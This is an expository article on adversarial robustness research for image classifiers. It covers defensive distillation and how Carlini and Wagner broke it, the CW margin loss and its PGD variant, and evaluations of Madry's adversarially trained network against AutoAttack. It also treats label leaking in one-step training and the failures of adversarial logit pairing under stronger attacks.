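The MNIST column is the source of the claim that defensive distillation cuts attack success from 95% to less than 0.5%. The last figure in that column corresponds to four of 900 targets. Clean accuracy changed by less than 1.4 points on either dataset, so the defense seemed to have almost no drawback.

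Papernot and colleagues also measured the gradients. On CIFAR-10, the average size of the gradient was below $10^{-40}$ for 8 of the 10,000 test images without distillation and for 7,908 of them at $T = 100$. They took this as confirmation that distillation had made the model smoother. But they were computing in single precision, where numbers this small are at or near the point of rounding to zero, so the measurement is at least as good evidence that the attack had no usable gradient.

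In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also worked against the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack that changes every colour value by the full perturbation budget. Defensive distillation had now withstood two quite different attacks, but both used gradients taken through softmax.

### Repairing the old attack

In the same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016) reported the first break of defensive distillation in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They made small changes to the existing saliency map attack and ran it on an MNIST network distilled at $T = 100$. The main change was to divide the logits by 100 before softmax, which restores the gradients. They also simplified pixel selection by choosing one pixel at a time instead of two. Targeted success rose to 96.4%, with an average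 of 36 pixels changed.

The modified attack succeeded 86% of the time on an ordinary network and changed 45 pixels on average. The distilled network was therefore slightly easier to attack, although Carlini and Wagner warn that the comparison is not entirely fair because they had tuned the attack to distilled networks.

Carlini and Wagner found that the saliency map attack also fails on distilled networks when it uses gradients of the logits, but for a different reason. This version compares the rise in the target's logit with the combined change in all the others. If changing a pixel would raise the target's logit by 10 and that of the least likely class by 15, the attack rejects the pixel, even though the least likely class has no chance of being predicted. Larger logits make such mistakes more harmful. A useful loss therefore also has to ignore irrelevant classes, which the CW loss does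 by including only the strongest rival.

When Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by $T$ before running the fast gradient sign method, distillation still protected the network, and they said they could not account for it. Vanishing gradients therefore do not fully explain why that attack fails. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) later reported that a targeted version of the gradient sign method gets past defensive distillation.

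### The original CW attack

The longer paper presents a new attack. It starts from the problem of finding the smallest change δ that makes the classifier $C$ answer with a chosen wrong class $t$:

$$\min_{\delta} \; D(x, x+\delta) \quad \text{such that} \quad C(x+\delta) = t, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

$D$ is a measure of distance, and colour values here run from 0 to 1. Gradient descent can't handle the condition $C(x+\delta) = t$, because the predicted class stays the same over a whole region and then jumps. Carlini and Wagner replace it with an objective $f$ that is zero or negative exactly when the model answers $t$, and add this to the distance:

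$$\min_{\delta} \; D(x, x+\delta) + c \cdot f(x+\delta)$$

The constant $c$ sets how much misclassification counts relative to distance. Szegedy and colleagues had used the same form in 2013, typically with cross-entropy as the objective. Carlini and Wagner compared seven objectives on 1,000 MNIST cases, using the ℓ2 distance (the ordinary straight-line distance between two images). They tried a random target class and also the hardest of the nine:

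| Objective | Random target: success | Mean distance | Hardest target: success | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$: cross-entropy | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 7.76 |
| $f_2$: margin between probabilities | 44% | 3.22 | 18% | 2.93 |
| $f_3$: smoothed $f_2$ | 44% | 3.47 | 17% | 3.09 |
| $f_4$: shortfall of the target's probability from 0.5 | 55% | 4.03 | 24% | 3.55 |
| $f_5$: logarithm of the target's probability | 100% | 3.58 | 100% | 6.42 |
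| $f_6$: margin between logits | 100% | 3.47 | 100% | 6.03 |
| $f_7$: smoothed $f_6$ | 100% | 3.53 | 100% | 6.20 |

The distances average only the successful attacks, so the low figures for $f_2$ to $f_4$ come from easy cases. Cross-entropy always succeeded, but with perturbations about 25% larger than those of the logit margin. The clearest comparison is between $f_2$ and $f_6$, which use the same formula on probabilities and on logits. Going from probabilities to logits raised success on random targets from 44% to 100%. The lead of $f_6$ over $f_5$ and $f_7$ is small. (The formula printed for $f_5$ takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive, so it must contain a misprint.)

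Carlini and Wagner attribute the weakness of $f_1$ and $f_4$ to the lack of a single constant $c$ that suits the whole attack. As an image moves in a straight line towards an adversarial example, the target's logit rises almost linearly, but its probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the start and steep near the end. For $f_1$, they measured an average gradient of $2^{-20}$ at the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the nearest adversarial example, a ratio of about half a million. A value of $c$ large enough to change the image at the start is therefore far too large by the end, and the distance term then has little influence. The gradient of the logit margin changes much less, so one value of $c$ works throughout.

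This argument is about ordinary networks and does not involve rounding to zero. It doesn't apply to CW100, which has no distance term or $c$ and keeps only the sign of the gradient. The reasons to use the margin loss in CW100 are that it protects against vanishing gradients and focuses on the strongest competing class.

### Valid pixels, the search over c, and confidence

The altered image has to stay between 0 and 1. Clipping each value after every step, as PGD does, can upset optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. Carlini and Wagner instead introduce a new variable $w$ for each colour value:

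$$x + \delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(w) + 1\big)$$

Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, any $w$ gives a valid colour, and the optimiser can change $w$ freely. A $w$ of 0 gives mid-grey, 2 gives 0.982 and −2 gives 0.018. In the comparison of objectives, this choice mattered little for the logit margin. Clipping after each step gave slightly smaller perturbations, 3.41 on average against 3.47 with tanh.

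The best $c$ is usually the smallest one for which the attack succeeds. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1, while above 1 it always succeeded but with larger perturbations. Carlini and Wagner find this value by binary search. When they compared objectives, they tried 20 values of $c$ with 10,000 optimisation steps each, or 200,000 gradient steps for one image and one target class. That is 2,000 times as many as CW100 takes. They used 10,000 steps per value as a precaution, although 1,000 usually came close to the best result.

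The final objective contains the confidence setting κ:

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} z_i - z_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

At κ = 0, the margin loss stops falling once the target class's logit equals the largest other logit. Only the distance term then has any effect, and it moves the image back towards the original until the target logit is about to fall below the other. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives this as the advantage of the margin loss over cross-entropy. A positive κ makes the attack continue until the target logit exceeds the largest other logit by κ.

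Carlini and Wagner also used such high-confidence examples to break distillation without gradients from the distilled network. They made adversarial examples on an ordinary MNIST network and tested them on a distilled one. At κ = 40, all of them fooled the distilled network. Between two ordinary networks, nearly all transferred at κ = 20, so distillation did make transfer somewhat harder.

### Three distances

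The attack comes in three versions. The ℓ2 version is the one described so far, with the squared ℓ2 distance as $D$.

The ℓ0 version aims to change as few pixels as possible, regardless of how much each one changes. A count of changed pixels has no useful gradient, so this version runs the ℓ2 attack repeatedly. After each run, it finds the pixel whose change contributed least to the misclassification, restores its original value, and keeps it fixed in later runs. It stops when the ℓ2 attack no longer succeeds with the remaining pixels.

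For ℓ∞, the distance used in the CE and CW columns, Carlini and Wagner penalise every change above a threshold. The threshold starts at the full colour scale and drops by 10% each time the attack keeps all changes below it. Putting the largest change into the formula directly works badly, because the attack then shrinks only that change. Another may grow past it in the meantime, and the attack goes back and forth between the two.

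All three versions succeeded on every image, with or without distillation. The table gives the mean size of the perturbation for a random target class, with distillation at $T = 100$:

| Distance | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 (pixels) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| ℓ2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

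Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no value. This is fair for MNIST but a little strong for CIFAR-10, where the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations had to be about 80% larger than without distillation. Even so, the ℓ∞ distance was only 0.023, or about 6 levels on the scale from 0 to 255, which is within the usual budget of 8. That figure is for a target chosen at random, whereas an untargeted attacker could choose whichever class is easiest.

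The effect of temperature is stronger evidence. Carlini and Wagner trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found, as Papernot and colleagues had, that the saliency map attack failed more often as the temperature rose. With their own ℓ2 attack, the distance to the nearest adversarial example had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05). Raising the temperature had made adversarial examples harder for the saliency map attack to find without moving them further away. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) accordingly describes defensive distillation as an example of gradient masking.

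The new attack was much better than earlier ones at finding small ℓ0 and ℓ2 perturbations on ordinary networks, but only slightly better under ℓ∞. On CIFAR-10, the average ℓ∞ perturbation for a random target was 0.013 with the new attack and 0.014 with the older iterative gradient sign method, which is essentially PGD without a random start. For the easiest target, the older method did better, with 0.0078 against 0.0092, and it was about ten times faster. On distilled networks, however, the older method failed, as did all the other earlier attacks. Sign steps therefore already searched well enough on ordinary networks under an ℓ∞ budget, and the loss was the most useful part of the new attack to borrow.

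### What CW100 keeps

CW100 puts that loss into PGD and drops the rest:

| | Original CW attack | CW100 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Smallest perturbation that succeeds | Any success within the budget |
| Loss | Margin between logits | Margin between logits |
| Wrong class | Chosen in advance | Any |
| Constant $c$ | Found by search | None |
| Valid pixels | Change of variables | Projection |
| Optimiser | Adam, often thousands of steps | 100 sign steps |
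| Result per image | A distance | Correct or incorrect |

The signs also differ, although both attacks push a wrong class's logit above the others. The original attack minimises the largest non-target logit minus the target logit, while CW100 maximises the largest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit.

The original attack gives more information in principle. If it found the true minimum for every image, an evaluator could calculate the robust accuracy at any budget by counting the images whose minimum lies above it. But the search can miss smaller perturbations, so the count is again an upper bound. It is also only a good bound if the attack minimised the distance that defines the budget. For example, an ℓ2 perturbation of 0.33, the CIFAR-10 average for ordinary networks, could be a single colour value changed by 84 levels. This far exceeds an ℓ∞ budget of 8 levels, but counting it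 as a failed attack would not show whether another successful perturbation exists within the budget.

### One model, several "CW" figures

The appendix to Wang and Zhang's paper shows how far apart the two attacks can be. They ran the original CW attack on R-MC-LA+, their most robust CIFAR-10 model, using the default settings of a software package and two common choices of learning rate and iteration count. The clean accuracy below is also from the appendix. The last two rows come from the main text, where the CW100 figure is an average over three networks of the same kind:

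| Attack on R-MC-LA+ | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 92.8 |
| Original CW, learning rate 0.01, 1,000 iterations | 88.2 |
| Original CW, learning rate 0.1, 100 iterations | 65.4 |
| CW100 | 60.7 |
| PGD with the CW loss, 1,000 steps | 59.3 |

The two runs of the original attack differ by almost 23 points. The run with ten times as many iterations is much weaker, lowering accuracy by less than 5 points. Both runs are weaker than CW100, even though Wang and Zhang describe the original attack elsewhere in the paper as one of the strongest available. Both set the constant $c$ to 100. Wang and Zhang don't say in the appendix which distance the attack minimised or how it handled the budget of 8, so the cause of the gap is hard to establish. The ordering of the figures still shows that 88.2% reflects a badly configured attack and not the model's robustness.

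The choice of setting even determines which of two defences looks better. In the same appendix table, Wang and Zhang list TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, at 81.2% under the original CW attack. R-MC-LA+ is either 7 points ahead of TRADES or nearly 16 behind, depending on the setting. Wang and Zhang probably did not run the attack on TRADES themselves, since their figures for its clean accuracy and two other attacks match those in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), the paper that introduced TRADES. The 81.2% may therefore come from settings that differ from both of those used for R-MC-LA+.

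*Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (2020) also evaluates a TRADES network, which keeps 53.6% accuracy under an attack labelled "C&W" and 54.5% under PGD-100. This network was trained separately, but its clean accuracy of 84.0% is close to the 84.9% in Wang and Zhang's table, so training differences can hardly account for a gap of almost 28 points. The similar accuracies under "C&W" and PGD-100 suggest that "C&W" here means PGD with the margin loss.

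A column headed "CW" or "C&W" may therefore refer to either attack, and readers have to check the settings to tell which. A budget, a step size and a step count indicate PGD with the CW loss. A constant $c$, a learning rate, a number of binary search steps or a result given as a mean distance indicates the original attack. If the settings are missing and a model's accuracy under CW is far above its accuracy under PGD, the CW attack should be presumed to have failed until someone shows otherwise. The ambiguity persists in recent work. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) uses "CW" for the original attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation.

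## Madry's adversarially trained model, on which the attacks agree

Cross-entropy attacks fail on distilled networks because softmax leaves them almost no gradient, but on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues they work slightly better than attacks with the CW loss. This network became the usual baseline for later defences, and the 2017 paper's attacks on it became the usual tests. Croce and Hein credit the multi-step attack on cross-entropy jointly to Mądry's group and to an earlier paper by Alexey Kurakin and colleagues. Mądry and colleagues trained their network against this attack and argued that no other gradient attack would do much better.

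### The training attack and the first tests

During training, the attack took 7 steps of size 2 from a random start, with a budget of 8. It ran only once per image in each pass over the training data, since the next pass would use a new random start. The hardest test on CIFAR-10 used the same budget and step size with 20 steps. Wang and Zhang later labelled this attack CE20. Mądry and colleagues report that other settings did not lower accuracy significantly. They also ran PGD with the CW loss for 30 steps, so CW100 is essentially a longer version of a test from the same paper.

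| Attack | None | One step | CE, 7 steps | CE, 20 steps | CW, 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 87.3 | 56.1 | 50.0 | 45.8 | 46.8 |

More steps lower the accuracy, as they should if the gradients are useful. Testing only with the 7-step training attack would have overstated robustness by at least 4.2 points. Attacks without access to the network's gradients were much weaker. Adversarial images made on a separately trained copy left 64.2% accuracy, and those made on an ordinary network left 86.0%, barely below the accuracy on clean images.

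The exact attack used in training seems to matter little. Wang and Zhang trained one copy of the model with the original 7 steps of size 2 and another with 2 steps of size 8. Under the 100-step cross-entropy attack (CE100), the first kept 47.2% accuracy and the second 46.2%.

Mądry and colleagues don't report restarts for CIFAR-10, but they do for their MNIST network, which they attacked with a budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1:

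| Accuracy on MNIST (%) | 1 start | 20 starts |
|---|---|---|
| CE, 40 steps | 93.2 | 90.4 |
| CE, 100 steps | 91.8 | 89.3 |

Increasing the number of starts from one to twenty at 40 steps lowers accuracy by 2.8 points, while increasing the number of steps from 40 to 100 with one start lowers it by 1.4 points. The restarts also require more computation, at 800 steps per image against 100. The CW loss again gives the weaker attack, leaving accuracy at 94.0% after 40 steps from one start.

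### The argument from many starting points

Maximising the loss inside the budget is generally hard because the loss surface can have many peaks, and gradient steps only climb the nearest one. Mądry and colleagues examined these peaks by running PGD from many random points around the same image. In 20 runs per image, the loss rose quickly and then levelled off at similar values. For a handful of images, they used 100,000 starting points each, and the final losses still fell in a narrow range with no outliers.

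The runs found many distinct peaks of nearly the same height. Their end points were about as far apart as two random points inside the budget, and the directions from the original image to these points were nearly perpendicular to one another. Along the line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point.

From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that an attack using only gradients of the loss would not find much higher peaks than PGD. If so, a network trained to withstand PGD should withstand every attack of that kind. They acknowledged that much higher isolated peaks could exist, but expected gradient methods to have difficulty finding them. In the preprint's abstract, they describe a guarantee that "would protect against any adversary", but in the ICLR abstract they limit this to "a well-defined class of adversaries".

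The experiment shows that one optimiser, applied to one loss, reliably ends at about the same loss value. For several reasons, this doesn't settle whether a better point exists.

Random starts can miss small regions. If the starting points that lead to a much higher peak make up a millionth of the volume inside the perturbation budget, 100,000 independent starts will miss all of them about 90% of the time. An attack with a different loss or step rule might reach that peak from an ordinary starting point.

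Similar final losses can also come from an attack that fails in the same way every time. If a correctly classified image has such large logits that the cross-entropy gradient underflows, every run returns its starting point with a loss of almost zero, and the losses are even more concentrated than in Mądry's experiment. The rising loss curves rule out this extreme case for Mądry's networks, but milder failures could also produce a plateau. In Croce and Hein's test, PGD with a fixed step size levelled off at too low a loss on some networks, including these.

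Finally, a small difference in loss can change whether an image counts as correctly classified, since that depends on which side of the decision boundary it ends up on. Suppose two runs on the same image leave the true class with probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48, and a single wrong class has nearly all the rest. The cross-entropy losses are 0.65 and 0.73, which would look like agreement on a histogram, but only the second run has made the model misclassify the image.

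### Later attacks on the same networks

A public contest tested the conjecture better. In *cifar10 challenge*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) invited researchers to attack a CIFAR-10 network trained by their method. They kept its weights secret until December 2017, when they released them and opened a leaderboard for white-box attacks. Their own first entries reduced its accuracy to 47.04% with 20 steps on the cross-entropy loss and to 47.76% with 20 steps on the CW loss.

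In August 2018, Tianhang Zheng submitted the same cross-entropy attack with ten random restarts, which lowered accuracy to 45.21%. The restarts alone added 183 errors on 10,000 images, even though Mądry and colleagues had found that restarts hardly change the final loss. Zheng's Distributionally Adversarial Attack, a different method, lowered accuracy to 44.71%.

Croce and Hein later tested the released network with 100 steps, a step size of a quarter of the budget and five restarts. Its accuracy was 44.83% under cross-entropy, 45.82% under the CW loss and 44.04% under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack figure is 3.00 points below the leaderboard's original CE20 figure but only 0.79 points below CE100 with restarts, so longer runs and a few restarts account for most of the difference between CE20 and AutoAttack on this network.

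The conjecture therefore holds up fairly well on CIFAR-10. The main evidence is that the later attacks did not find many more errors.

The attacks agree less closely on MNIST. Square Attack, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, is a random search that queries the model and uses no gradients. It lowered the accuracy of Mądry's MNIST network to 88.56%, while none of the three gradient-based attacks in the ensemble got below 90.57%. A gradient-free attack outperforming gradient-based ones is a standard symptom of gradient masking. The difference is only 2 points, and it shrinks to less than 1 when the cross-entropy attack with the shrinking step size has five starts. The conjecture only covers attacks that use gradients, so this result isn't strictly a counterexample, but it shows that PGD had missed some adversarial examples. The symptom was absent on CIFAR-10, where Square Attack left accuracy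 at 53.10%, far above the gradient attacks.

### The CE and CW columns side by side

Several different networks appear under Mądry's name in later tables. The CIFAR-10 results with both losses are:

| Network and evaluation | Steps | CE (%) | CW (%) | CW minus CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 paper | 20 (CE), 30 (CW) | 45.8 | 46.8 | 1.0 |
| Released network, leaderboard | 20 | 47.04 | 47.76 | 0.72 |
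| Retrained by Wang and Zhang | 20 | 47.6 | 48.6 | 1.0 |
| Retrained by Wang and Zhang | 100 | 47.2 | 48.1 | 0.9 |
| Released network, Croce and Hein | 100, five restarts | 44.83 | 45.82 | 0.99 |

Cross-entropy is the stronger loss in every row, by about a point. Wang and Zhang found the same on SVHN, where their retrained network kept 42.1% accuracy under CE100 and 43.4% under CW100. CW results therefore don't make a cross-entropy column redundant. A plausible but untested explanation is that when the cross-entropy gradient is intact, as it seems to be here, pushing up several wrong classes at once may help because the attack depends less on which one is the runner-up. The order can change with the number of steps. On the leaderboard, a one-step attack left 54.92% accuracy with the CW loss and 55.55% with cross-entropy.

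The cross-entropy attack lowers accuracy more than CW does, which is slightly surprising because the network was trained against a cross-entropy attack. If training had only made the network resistant to that particular loss, accuracy should be lower under CW than under cross-entropy. The opposite result is evidence against this kind of overfitting, though not against every kind of masking.

On a model like this, reporting results for more attacks adds little, and the scores depend more on which copy of the network a paper uses. Wang and Zhang list two copies in one table, and their retrained version scores 1.8 points higher under CE20 than the network from the original paper. A defence that beats "Madry" by a point or two may therefore owe its lead to the version chosen for comparison.

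### Agreement with a larger gap to AutoAttack

It would be convenient if agreement between CE100 and CW100 meant that both were close to the true robust accuracy. A model from Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, shows that it doesn't. They extended adversarial training to unlabelled images, which are much cheaper to collect than labelled ones. Croce and Hein list the model under Alayrac's name. They also tested a network from a software library that Logan Engstrom and colleagues in Mądry's group released in 2019. The attack settings are the same as in their test of Mądry's network:

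| Model | Clean (%) | CE100 (%) | CW100 (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Lower column minus AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.14 | 44.83 | 45.82 | 44.04 | 0.79 |
| Engstrom | 87.03 | 51.90 | 52.17 | 49.25 | 2.65 |
| Alayrac | 86.46 | 60.72 | 61.85 | 56.03 | 4.69 |

The CE100 and CW100 accuracies differ by 1.0 point on Mądry's network and 1.1 points on Alayrac's, but the gap to AutoAttack is almost six times as large on Alayrac's. The two accuracies are closest on Engstrom's network, within 0.3 points of each other, yet both are more than 2.6 points above AutoAttack's. A reader could not tell from the CE100 and CW100 columns which of the three models has the largest gap.

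Most of the gap on Alayrac's model comes from which wrong class the attack pursues. Croce and Hein ran PGD with a shrinking step size and a rescaled version of the CW margin. Accuracy was 62.03% when the attack could pursue any wrong class, and 56.27% when they ran it once for each of the nine wrong classes and counted an image as broken if any run succeeded. The same change on Mądry's network lowered accuracy only from 46.03% to 44.28%. It seems that many images on Alayrac's model could be pushed into a wrong class that the untargeted attack wasn't pursuing.

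The targeted version used nine runs per image and the untargeted one used five, so some of the improvement could come from the extra runs. Their effect is probably small, because with cross-entropy and the same shrinking step size, going from one run to five lowered accuracy on Alayrac's model by only 0.31 points, from 60.17% to 59.86%.

CE100 and CW100 both miss these images because neither attack targets one wrong class for the whole run. Since they share this limitation, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between attacks that work differently. Square Attack wouldn't have exposed the problem either, since it left accuracy at 66.37%, well above the figures in both columns.

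The model's original evaluation did not rely on these two attacks. Croce and Hein give its previously reported robust accuracy as 56.30%, only 0.27 points above AutoAttack, so a careful evaluation in 2019 could already find nearly all of the errors AutoAttack finds. The difference between CE100 and AutoAttack matters most when comparing models. Alayrac's model is 15.9 points more robust than Mądry's under CE100 and 12.0 points more robust under AutoAttack. The improvement is real, but about a quarter of the CE100 gain comes from images that CE100 failed to break.

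## One-step training and logit pairing, where the number of steps decides the result

Going from 20 to 100 steps lowers the accuracy of Mądry's network by less than half a point, so a CE100 column is hardly worth five times the computation there. The extra steps matter far more on other models. Wang and Zhang's reason for running long attacks is that a model with masked gradients can withstand a short attack but fail under one with many steps. Networks trained on one-step attacks show this most clearly, and a defence called logit pairing shows it on ImageNet.

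### Networks that do better under attack

Adversarial training with a one-step attack takes much less computation than with Mądry's seven steps. Wang and Zhang trained six CIFAR-10 networks this way with the usual budget of 8, using three attacks, each with and without a random start. One attack raises the loss on the true class, as the fast gradient sign method does. The other two push the image towards a wrong class, either the one to which the network assigns the lowest probability or the one to which it assigns the highest.

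| Training attack (one step) | Clean (%) | One step (%) | One step, random start (%) | CE7 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Away from true class | 55.2 | 99.1 | 68.6 | 0.0 |
| Same, random start | 89.8 | 55.8 | 63.6 | 48.0 |
| Towards least likely class | 92.6 | 97.9 | 86.2 | 0.0 |
| Same, random start | 91.4 | 46.6 | 56.6 | 36.0 |
| Towards likeliest wrong class | 86.4 | 70.7 | 73.0 | 40.3 |
| Same, random start | 89.9 | 62.6 | 70.2 | 48.4 |

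The first network classifies 99.1% of images correctly after a one-step attack and none after a seven-step attack. Its accuracy on clean images is 55.2%, so the one-step attack changes the network's answer from wrong to right on at least 43.9% of the test images.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, had already seen this on ImageNet and named it label leaking. Their network was 76.6% accurate on clean images and 88.7% accurate on images attacked in one step with a budget of 8. They define a label as leaked if the network correctly classifies an attacked image made with the true label but misclassifies one made without it.

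The leak is possible because the attack computes its perturbation from the true class. A single step adds 8 to some colour values and subtracts 8 from others, in a pattern that depends on the label. The weights adjusted in training both determine this pattern and classify the resulting image, so a network can learn to produce a pattern that reveals the class. This may also explain why Wang and Zhang's first network had poor accuracy on clean images, which don't carry the pattern. Kurakin and colleagues attacked only half of each training batch, and their network stayed accurate on clean images.

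Kurakin and colleagues found that label leaking vanished when the attack did not use the true label, and recommended such attacks for one-step tests. That remedy is not fully reliable. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even when the attack has no access to true labels, and treats it as a natural result of adversarial training. Wang and Zhang's third network, trained on attacks aimed at the least likely class, still did better under the ordinary one-step attack than on clean images.

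Avoiding the leak does not make a network robust either. Kurakin and colleagues trained a network on a one-step attack that targeted the least likely class. Its accuracy was 74.5% under the same attack at a budget of 8, but 3.0% under ten steps of size 1 towards that class. A network with no adversarial training had 1.8% accuracy under the ten-step attack.

### How training defeats a single step

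A one-step attack relies on the loss rising in the direction of the gradient all the way to the edge of the budget. Suppose the loss is 0.5 at the original image, 3 at a distance of 2 and 0.01 at a distance of 8. The gradient at the original image points uphill, but a step of 8 passes the peak and lands where the network gives the right answer a probability close to 1. An attack with steps of 2 reaches the peak on its first step.

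*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) shows that one-step training can end in this state. The training loss is near zero both when the network is robust and when the one-step attack misses the high-loss points, so the objective does not favour the robust solution.

They examined the adversarially trained ImageNet network from Kurakin and colleagues and found that it was close to the non-robust solution. The perturbations from one-step and multi-step attacks had an average cosine similarity of 0.13 on an ordinary network of the same design and 0.02 on the adversarially trained one (1 would mean the same direction and 0 no relation). The adversarially trained network's gradients were larger on average than the ordinary network's, at 0.17 against 0.10, so they had not vanished the way they do after defensive distillation, but they were poor guides to where the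 loss was high.

Attacks that avoid these gradients did better. Perturbations copied from a different, undefended network caused errors on 36.3% of images, compared with 26.6% for one-step perturbations computed on the trained network itself. Tramèr and colleagues also devised a one-step attack that first moves a small random distance to escape the sharply curved region around the image.

In Wang and Zhang's table, adding a random start to the one-step attack lowers accuracy from 99.1% to 68.6% on the first network and from 97.9% to 86.2% on the third. On the other four networks it makes the attack weaker, as it normally does. If a random start makes a one-step attack stronger, that is therefore itself a warning sign.

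A random start during training largely prevents the problem, probably because the step no longer begins at a fixed point around which the network can distort the loss. Adding a random start to the first training attack raised CE7 accuracy from zero to 48.0%, compared with 51.2% for Wang and Zhang's copy of Mądry's network. Under CE20, the two networks scored 42.9% and 47.6%, so one-step training was still somewhat worse. With training budgets of 12 or 16, however, Wang and Zhang saw label leaking and gradient masking again, and for ImageNet they used two steps instead of one.

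The failure can be detected during training. According to *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020), one-step and multi-step attacks reach similar losses early in one-step training, but the losses diverge once the network begins to mask its gradients. With multi-step training, the difference stays small throughout.

### Adversarial logit pairing on ImageNet

Running a few extra steps would have exposed the one-step networks immediately. A less obvious case is Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*. Their defence adds a term to adversarial training that compares the logits of each clean image $x_i$ with those of its attacked version $\tilde{x}_i$:

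$$J(\theta) + \lambda \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} D\big(z(x_i), z(\tilde{x}_i)\big)$$

$J$ is the usual adversarial training loss on a batch, $D$ measures the distance between two sets of logits, and λ sets the weight of that distance. If the logits are (6, 1, 0) for a clean image and (2, 1, 0) for the attacked one, the network classifies both correctly, but the new term still penalises the difference in the first logit. Kannan and colleagues reasoned that ordinary adversarial training only teaches a network that both images belong to the same class, while pairing also teaches it that the attacked image resembles this particular clean image.

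"Adversarial Logit Pairing" trained an ImageNet network with a budget of 16 and reported 27.9% accuracy under the strongest of its white-box attacks. Adversarial training on a mixture of clean and attacked images gave 3.9%, and the best earlier result was 1.5%. The white-box attacks took at most 10 steps of at most 2 levels each, and all targeted either a random class or the least likely one.

The choice of targeted attacks followed advice from Anish Athalye and colleagues. ImageNet's 1,000 classes include very similar dog breeds, and an untargeted attack may only swap one breed for another. But robustness to targeted attacks is a weaker claim than robustness to untargeted ones. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) argue that the advice, which Athalye had co-written, was about evaluating attacks and was never meant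 as a standard for showing that a defence is secure.

Engstrom and colleagues first ran the evaluation code that Kannan and colleagues had released. Raising the number of steps from the default of 20 to 100 lowered accuracy significantly. They then wrote their own PGD attack and ran it for up to 1,000 steps, with the same budget of 16. With random targets, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the network predicted the attacker's chosen class on 98.6% of images. The untargeted attack lowered accuracy to 0.1%, so the switch from targeted to untargeted attacks accounts for almost none of the drop.

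For individual images, they plotted the loss at each step on the defended network and on an ordinary one. Around some images, the loss was lower and bumpier on the defended network. The attack needed more steps on that network but still succeeded, so logit pairing had slowed the attack down without removing the adversarial examples.

The 27.9% and 0.6% figures come from different networks. Kannan and colleagues accepted the 0.6% result for the released model but told Engstrom and colleagues that the figures in their own paper came from other, unreleased models. The released model may also have been a weaker version of the defence. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) point out that its training applied the classification loss only to clean images, whereas Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended applying it to attacked images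 as well.

### Step size and restarts

Mosbach and colleagues tested logit pairing more widely, including two methods from the same paper that take less compute because they need no attacks during training. Clean logit pairing makes the logits of randomly paired clean images similar, even if they belong to different classes. Logit squeezing penalises large logits. Kannan and colleagues had reported 86.4% accuracy for squeezing on MNIST under a 40-step attack.

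The table gives accuracy under three versions of PGD on 1,000 test images. On MNIST, with a budget of 76.5 levels, the default attack takes 40 steps of 2.55 and the longer one takes 200 steps of 50. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the budget is 16, the default attack takes 10 steps of 2, and the longer one takes 400 steps of 4. The last column adds 10,000 restarts on MNIST and 100 on the other two datasets. The attacks on Tiny ImageNet target a random class.

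| Dataset and training | Default (%) | More and larger steps (%) | With restarts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean logit pairing | 62.4 | 29.1 | 4.1 |
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6 | 39.0 | 5.0 |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 95.2 | 92.7 | 88.0 |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 27.0 | 7.0 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.0 | 7.6 | 6.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet, released adversarial logit pairing | 31.8 | 10.0 | 3.6 |
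| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training | 25.5 | 19.5 | 16.3 |

Logit squeezing is 11 points better than adversarial training on CIFAR-10 under the default attack but 5 points worse under the strongest attack. The ranking also reverses on Tiny ImageNet, although that comparison is less controlled because Kannan and colleagues had first trained the released model on full ImageNet.

The second column changes both the step size and the number of steps, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. The last column isolates the effect of restarts, which reduce the adversarial accuracy of logit squeezing on MNIST from 39.0% to 5.0%. This takes up to two million steps per image, far more than evaluations normally use.

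Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images and found many separate peaks on the logit-pairing models. An attack that climbs a low peak stays there however many steps remain, but a larger step may move it off the peak, and a restart may begin near a higher one. They also ran 10,000 restarts on single images. On some images, only a few starting points led to a cross-entropy loss above $-\ln 0.1$, or about 2.3. Above that value, the attack must have succeeded, because the true class has a probability below 0.1 and at least one of the other nine classes has a higher one.

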